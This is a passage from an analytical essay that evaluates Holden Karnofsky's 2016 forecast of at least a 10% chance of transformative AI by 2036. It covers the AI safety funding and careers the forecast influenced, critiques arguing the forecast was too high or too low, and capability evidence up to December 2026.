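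*An overview of the AI safety funding situation* uses public grant records to estimate spending in later years on research into risks from advanced AI. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives the funder's own, broader totals, and the *AI safety funder bulletin* compares Coefficient Giving with other funders.

| Year | Amount | Source and coverage |
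|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $46 million | *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*: research on risks from advanced AI |
| 2024 | $63.6 million | The same |
| 2024 | $168 million | Coefficient Giving: technical safety, security and field-building |
| 2025 | $351 million | The same |
| 2025 | About $400 million | *AI safety funder bulletin*: public grants from two of the funder's funds |
| 2026 | Over $1 billion expected | Coefficient Giving: technical safety, security and field-building |

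In August 2026, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

The 2016 forecast explains the start of this spending much better than it explains the recent surge. In 2024, Open Philanthropy wrote that it had begun funding work on these risks "in part because we thought AI had the potential to be transformative". Karnofsky had also said that the work would have been a lower priority if the chance of transformative AI within 20 years had been negligible. But in 2026, the head of AI grantmaking gave newer reasons for going faster, including rapid progress in AI, the rise of coding agents, AI companies' revenue and the prospect of more donors. One team now plans specifically for transformative AI within the next few years. The forecast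 contributed to the surge by prompting an early start, so experienced staff and established grantees were in place when the later evidence arrived.

The style of grantmaking has also changed. In 2016 Karnofsky wanted to seek a lot of input and reflect at length before any major grant. In 2026 Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for an institute to draw top mathematicians into AI safety, and it did so 12 days after first talking with the institute's founder, Jacob Tsimerman. But staff time is still the main constraint.

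Coefficient Giving dominates the field less than it did. By the bulletin's figures, it provided over 70% of the listed funders' AI safety money in 2025 but will provide under 60% in 2026. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is one of the new funders and is expected to give $250 million.

It is harder to say what this money achieved. Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* claimed that the organization's early commitment had helped raise awareness of AI risk. It pointed to the Center for AI Safety, a grantee whose 2023 statement on extinction risk was signed by many leading researchers, and to grantees' contributions to the UK's AI Safety Summit. The funding was connected to these events, but this account comes from the funder, and ChatGPT had just drawn worldwide attention to AI.

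### Careers

The best-documented link between the 2016 posts and people's careers is a fellowship. Karnofsky proposed fellowships in the companion post, Dewey announced plans to offer them to PhD students in 2017, and the first class followed in 2018. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* lists $2.325 million for the 2019 class, $2.3 million for 2020, $1 million for 2021 and $1.84 million for 2022, or about $7.5 million in total. These grants show that Open Philanthropy carried out its plan to fund a pipeline of researchers, but not how many fellows would have worked on AI safety anyway.

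The forecast could also influence careers less directly, through career advice. Open Philanthropy funded 80,000 Hours, a charity that advises people on high-impact careers, in 2018, 2019 and 2020, partly for its influence on AI governance. The online version of Dewey's talk, which includes the 10% forecast, also refers readers to 80,000 Hours for advice on how to help. Some readers may have changed careers as a result, but there is no count of how many did.

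No survey isolates Karnofsky's post as a reason for entering the field. Even if one asked about it, the post's effect would be hard to separate from that of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, AlphaGo's victory and, later, ChatGPT. Many people may also have taken jobs that Open Philanthropy's grants created without reading the post. The forecast probably influenced more careers by helping to fund them than by persuading readers, though no one has measured this.

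### Karnofsky and his advisers

The easiest careers to trace are those of the people behind the forecast. Amodei had moved from Google Brain to OpenAI by the time of the 2017 grant. He and Olah, who also went to OpenAI, later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, where Amodei is chief executive. Steinhardt became a professor at Berkeley and co-founded Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for understanding AI systems.

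Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy in 2024 and became a visiting scholar at Carnegie California, a policy research centre. In 2025 he joined Anthropic, whose president, Daniela Amodei, was by then his wife. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving the same year. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* explains that the new name reflects its growing work with several donors.

Anthropic did not exist in 2016, so a financial interest in it cannot have biased the original estimate. But Karnofsky and two of his three advisers went on to work at Anthropic, which is trying to build the technology they were forecasting, so they will have influenced the timing if transformative AI arrives by 2036.

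## Whether the forecast was too high or too low

Karnofsky also predicted in 2016 that his 10% forecast would probably hold up under a thorough investigation, which could be tested without waiting 20 years. Open Philanthropy later carried out several such investigations, and critics published their own.

### The case that 10% was too high

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) chose the year 2036 partly so that readers could compare his result with Karnofsky's. He forecast AGI, which he defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person and at no greater cost. He deliberately ignored how good AI systems had become. Instead, he considered someone who had been isolated since AI research began in 1956 and who learned each year only how many researchers and how much computing power the field had, and that AGI had not yet arrived. He asked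 what probability this person should give to AGI by the end of 2036.

He started from Laplace's rule of succession. If something has failed to happen in *N* trials, the rule puts its chance on the next trial at 1/(*N* + 2). Counting each year as a trial gives 64 failures by the end of 2020, so the chance of AGI is 1/66 in 2021 and 20% by the end of 2036. But the same rule implies that the founders of the field had a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten years.

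Davidson therefore replaced the 2 with a larger number, *m*, representing how hard AGI should have looked before anyone tried to build it. The chance of success on the first trial is then 1/*m*, and the chance of AGI between 2021 and 2036 is 16/(*m* + 79). That is about 9% if *m* is 100, 4% if it is 300 and 1.5% if it is 1,000.

To choose *m*, Davidson looked at history. Scientists often reach very ambitious goals within decades. In 1930, for example, physicists did not know about the strong nuclear force, and by 1945 they had built an atom bomb. So he allowed at least a 5% chance of success in the first 50 years, which keeps *m* at or below roughly 1,000. But technologies that transform society are very rare, so he kept *m* at 100 or above. He settled on 300, which gave him his estimate of 4%.

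Davidson then adjusted for the field's growth. The number of researchers in a typical field grows by about 4% a year, but in AI it was growing by about 11%. Counting every 4% of growth as a trial raised the estimate to 8%, and a similar adjustment for computing power raised it to 15%. After weighting the different approaches and allowing some chance that AGI is impossible, he arrived at 8%, with a range from 1% to 18%.

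This hardly conflicts with Karnofsky's forecast. AGI is usually the stricter standard, so someone could accept 8% for AGI and still put transformative AI above 10%. The numbers also depend on choices that Davidson called highly subjective. One commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a summary of the method, thought it made no sense to speak of even a "first trial". The method also leaves out what many people would consider the best evidence. Davidson found that ruling out AGI until the end of 2028 would roughly halve his figure for 2036. His more durable finding is that decades of failure do not justify a forecast much below 5%. Going that low would require other evidence, or having believed from the start that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

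Joe Halpern, a computer scientist who reviewed Davidson's report, thought the central estimate was probably as reasonable as any other but would not have bet money on it. He disliked using a single probability. A coin we know is fair and a coin we know nothing about both get a probability of one half for heads, although we know much more about the first. Karnofsky's statements about robustness were a rough attempt to deal with this problem.

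Halpern also doubted that the probability of AGI by 2036 was very interesting in itself, because people need a way to decide what to do. He preferred a rule based on regret, meaning how much worse someone does than they could have done. Davidson replied with an example in which investing in AI safety pays 3 if AGI is near and nothing if it is far away, while not investing pays 1 either way. Five models deserve equal weight, and only one implies that AGI is near. Investing therefore pays 0.6 on average, which is less than 1, so someone who maximises the average doesn't invest. But the worst regret is 1 from investing, if AGI is far away, and 2 from not investing, if AGI is near, so someone who wants to limit regret invests. A funder who wants to limit regret has less reason to care whether the right probability is 5% or 15%.

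Cotra's 2020 report, which did use evidence about AI systems, gave a higher best guess than Davidson's. She also gave the most conservative and most aggressive estimates she found plausible.

| Cotra's estimates in 2020 | Transformative AI by 2036 | Median year | Transformative AI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 2% | 2090 | 60% |
| Best guess | 18% | 2050 | 80% |
| Aggressive | 45% | 2040 | 90% |

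Her best guess supports Karnofsky's minimum, but her range shows that a careful person could have ended up well below it.

In *AI Timelines* (2021), Karnofsky drew on both reports to put the probability of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. He acknowledged that no robust expert consensus supported these figures and that no field of experts existed to produce one. He also no longer wanted to rely so heavily on people who build AI. Relying on them exclusively, he wrote, would be like relying on solar energy companies to forecast climate change. That comparison raises doubts about the 2016 forecast, which had rested mainly on the judgement of three AI researchers. He still thought people should act before a consensus formed, because after decades of waiting it could be too late.

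In 2022, a group of volunteers looked for faults in the 2021 forecast as part of a "red team" challenge. They checked three of its main sources and found probabilities for 2036 between 8% and 25%, which fit Karnofsky's claim. They mostly criticized how he had presented it. He had not explained how much weight he gave each source, his definition of transformative AI could have been more concrete, and six of his nine sources came from Open Philanthropy. The last criticism matters most because, although the investigations agreed fairly well with the 2016 forecast, Karnofsky's colleagues had done much of the work.

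Ari Allyn-Feuer, who worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders, an engineer at OpenAI, made the most thorough outside attempt to show that such forecasts were far too high. In a 2023 entry to an Open Philanthropy essay contest, they estimated a 0.4% chance of "transformative AGI" by 2043. They listed ten things that would have to happen, gave each a probability assuming the earlier ones had happened, and multiplied the ten probabilities. For example, they gave 60% to inventing the necessary algorithms, 16% to running costs below $25 an hour and 70% to avoiding derailment by war.

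Part of the gap comes from their definition, which required AI to do nearly all human work, including physical work, while Karnofsky's threshold was work that earns half the world's wages. But the definition doesn't explain the whole gap, because removing the step for cheap, capable robots and keeping the other numbers the same would still give only 0.7%.

Paul Christiano, a former adviser to Open Philanthropy, objected to the way Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiplied the probabilities of ten steps. He argued that a war over Taiwan would probably delay AGI but that AGI could still arrive by 2043, so avoiding war shouldn't be treated as a step that must succeed. He also thought they had neglected things that could speed progress up, above all AI that automates research. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that they had never claimed war would make AGI impossible, and that their percentages already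 allowed for AGI arriving despite one. Even so, a list made up mostly of ways to fail will tend to produce a low number, and they admitted that any framework with ten multiplied steps is "almost fated" to do so. Their argument is a good reason to doubt that AI will take over nearly all work by 2043, but a weaker reason to doubt a 10% chance of something less demanding.

### The case that 10% was too low

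In December 2025, Yudkowsky made the opposite complaint, that Open Philanthropy had expected AI much too late, let this belief control its funding, and promoted it at the expense of saner views. His main example was Cotra's median date, which was 30 years away when she published it. He asked insiders to show that people with shorter timelines had held real power over money or publicity before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

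Yudkowsky said in advance that a public concession of "10% AGI probability by 2036" would not change his mind, because he thought such statements had done harm. He compared them to a scene on a sinking ship, where one person is shouting at the passengers to get to the lifeboats and a few are starting to listen. Then someone in an expensive suit stands up and announces that expert analysis does suggest a 10% chance of the ship sinking as early as next week.

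The 2016 forecast was a minimum, so a true probability of 40% would not contradict it. But people often interpret "at least 10%" as "about 10%", and Yudkowsky objects to what they then do.

Yudkowsky's claim about funding looks wrong. A commenter on his post cited Karnofsky's 2016 post, which explains that AI risk would have had a lower priority without the 10% forecast. The commenter believed that most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety money had been aimed at scenarios in which AI arrives in less than 30 years, because many staff thought they could do more good in those scenarios. Dewey's 2017 account of the programme supports this, since the programme tested projects by whether they would help if AGI came within about 20 years. Another commenter, who had worked at a research centre funded by Open Philanthropy, recalled asking a staff member for an opinion. The staff member refused to give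 one because they did not want grantees to adopt the funder's views.

Yudkowsky was not persuaded. He thought ChatGPT, not Open Philanthropy, had finally made people take the danger seriously. He added that researchers funded by an organization that thinks AI is probably far off, and probably won't kill everyone, tend to write papers that do more harm than good. The commenter asked whether this meant the evidence about grants had no bearing on Yudkowsky's main complaint. Yudkowsky cited hired forecasters as an example of people telling a funder what it wants to hear. By his account, they gave AI only a 1% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Another commenter found what seemed to be the forecast he meant, and it gave at least 5%.

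The complaint about publicity is harder to dismiss. A third commenter recalled a private talk that about two people close to Open Philanthropy gave in 2018. The speakers said they wanted to take short timelines seriously, but they demanded confidentiality about this. They feared outsiders would conclude that AI was important to get involved in without also concluding that it was dangerous. The philosopher William MacAskill had the impression that people around Open Philanthropy generally expected AI sooner than Cotra's report projected.

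Some people in Karnofsky's circle gave higher probabilities than he did. Under the same post, Toby Ord, a philosopher who had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, published the results of an exercise he ran with its staff in 2017, a year after Karnofsky's forecast. Eight people drew their probabilities for AGI without seeing each other's. Their median dates were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. Six of the eight therefore thought AGI was more likely than not by 2036. Karnofsky had given a probability of at least 10% by that year for transformative AI, an easier milestone.

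Compared with most other forecasters, however, Open Philanthropy expected fast progress. In 2022, a group of superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, expected the largest AI training run to cost $35 million in 2024 and $100 million in 2030. Cotra had predicted in 2020 that there would be a $1 billion training run by 2025. A more alarming number seems unlikely to have convinced an audience that found even Open Philanthropy's actual predictions too bold, though nobody tried it.

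Karnofsky also replied, saying that in 2021 he had put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 10% or more, and could have sympathised with someone who said 40–50%. By the time of his reply, he put the chance above 50% by about 2031, and he accepted that his earlier forecasts might count as bad, depending on how foreseeable the change was. But he argued that making good decisions is different from making good forecasts. A trader, for example, needs to know whether to buy or sell and how to limit the risk, but doesn't need a precise probability for every future price. He had felt that a 10–50% chance was plenty to justify urgent action, and between 2016 and 2022 he had spent significant time asking what Open Philanthropy should do if only ten, five or three years remained.

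He also thought that following the people with the shortest timelines would often have led to worse decisions. Many of them wanted more money for technical research and less for policy, and some wanted Open Philanthropy to fund anything that could plausibly use the money. This is a reasonable defence of the grants, but it does not address the complaint about publicity, because readers who had seen only the 10% forecast would not have known about a private plan for AI arriving in three years.

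### Why the later dates moved

In 2022, Cotra moved her forecast earlier, to a 35% chance by 2036 and a median of about 2040. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) explains why her original median now looks too late. Cotra had estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative model and how soon developers could afford it. Her estimates of spending and the price of computing were close, but she greatly underestimated how much algorithmic improvements would let developers get from the same hardware. She had assumed an improvement of roughly 30% a year, based mainly on one study of image recognition, and the real figure was about 200%.

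Cotra's assumptions implied that AI training would improve about 3.6-fold a year, all factors combined, but the measured rate was 10.7-fold. Closing a gap of twelve orders of magnitude would take about 22 years at the assumed rate and about 12 at the measured one. When an analyst put the measured rates into a later model by Davidson, the model gave 2030 as the date for AGI.

Karnofsky's 2016 argument was vague, which had the advantage that his forecast did not depend on any of these numbers. Alexander notes that progress since 2020 has come largely from more computation within the same broad approach, so Karnofsky's bet on deep learning has held up very well.

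### How close AI had come by December 2026

Nobody can yet say that AI meets Karnofsky's detailed definition, but the gap has narrowed quickly. His description about jobs requires AI that can do the work that made up most of the world's jobs or wages in 2016. The closest to a direct test is the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

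The index covers projects that people can do on a computer and hand over when finished, whereas most jobs also involve colleagues, long-running responsibilities or physical work. A score of 41.3% therefore does not mean that AI can do 41.3% of the world's work. Even on the projects the index covers, a freelancer whose work was acceptable only about 41% of the time would soon lose their clients.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, ran a test closer to ordinary employment. It gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% against that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings, though two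 Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On this evidence, AI does not yet satisfy the description about jobs, even for desk work.

The evidence on science is more dramatic. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about the limits of efficient computation. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Alpöge guided the approach at first, but said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). These were among the most famous open problems in their fields, and computers have checked both proofs.

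But Karnofsky's description requires AI to develop a world-changing technology without human scientists. Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check each step and nobody has to run an experiment. The proofs show that AI can do some of the hardest thinking in science, but not that it could develop a new source of energy without help.

AI research may be a better candidate, since it also happens mostly on computers and its results improve the technology. METR, an independent evaluator, had access to Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Outsiders cannot fully check this, because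 Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. If the estimate is right, AI is already speeding up the work that might make it transformative, but people still do part of that work.

Someone who uses the growth-based definition can see the same progress and expect transformative AI much later. In December 2025, in a reply to Yudkowsky, Matthew Barnett gave a median of around 2045 for AI that would raise world growth tenfold. He thought Cotra's original median of about 2050 was still reasonable. Karnofsky's median of about 2031 and Barnett's of 2045 may therefore be forecasts of different events.

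### What remains of the 10%

To see how much opinion has changed, suppose that in 2016 someone gave transformative AI exactly a 10% chance of arriving by 2036, spread evenly at half a percentage point a year. A little over half of that probability falls before December 2026. If transformative AI has not arrived by then, the chance that it arrives by 2036 is about 5%.

Karnofsky's 10% was a minimum, and he never said the probability was spread evenly over the two decades. A technology that needs further breakthroughs is more likely to arrive late in the period than early. But even if the whole 10% fell in the second decade, the probability remaining after the first would be only 10%, compared with Cotra's 35% in 2022 and Karnofsky's more recent figure of over 50%.

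Moving from 5% to 50% requires evidence that is 19 times as likely if transformative AI is coming by 2036 as if it isn't. Starting from 10%, the evidence has to be nine times as likely. A single result is unlikely to be such strong evidence, since impressive benchmark scores could also appear in a world where AI stalls before it can do most jobs. Ten years of progress across language, programming, mathematics and freelance work could more plausibly be strong enough. The current evidence makes 10% look too low as an estimate for 2036, though it was defensible as a minimum in 2016.

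People can already judge the reasoning and intermediate predictions behind AGI forecasts, so one commenter, titotal, went too far in telling Yudkowsky that nobody could call anyone's AGI dates bad yet because AGI had not arrived. If transformative AI has not arrived by 2036, that will barely favour a 1% forecast over a 10% one, because the two forecasters will have given that outcome chances of 99% and 90%.

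If transformative AI arrives, that will favour a forecast of 10% over one of 1% by ten to one, and a forecast of 50% over one of 10% by five to one. It would not prove that 10% was too low, because things with a 10% chance do happen, and "at least 10%" is compatible with 90%. The usual way to test a forecaster is to collect many predictions made at 10% and see whether about one in ten comes true. Karnofsky's 2016 post contains only two comparable forecasts for the same period, on stem-cell meat and a cancer drug, and he put both at 5% or less.
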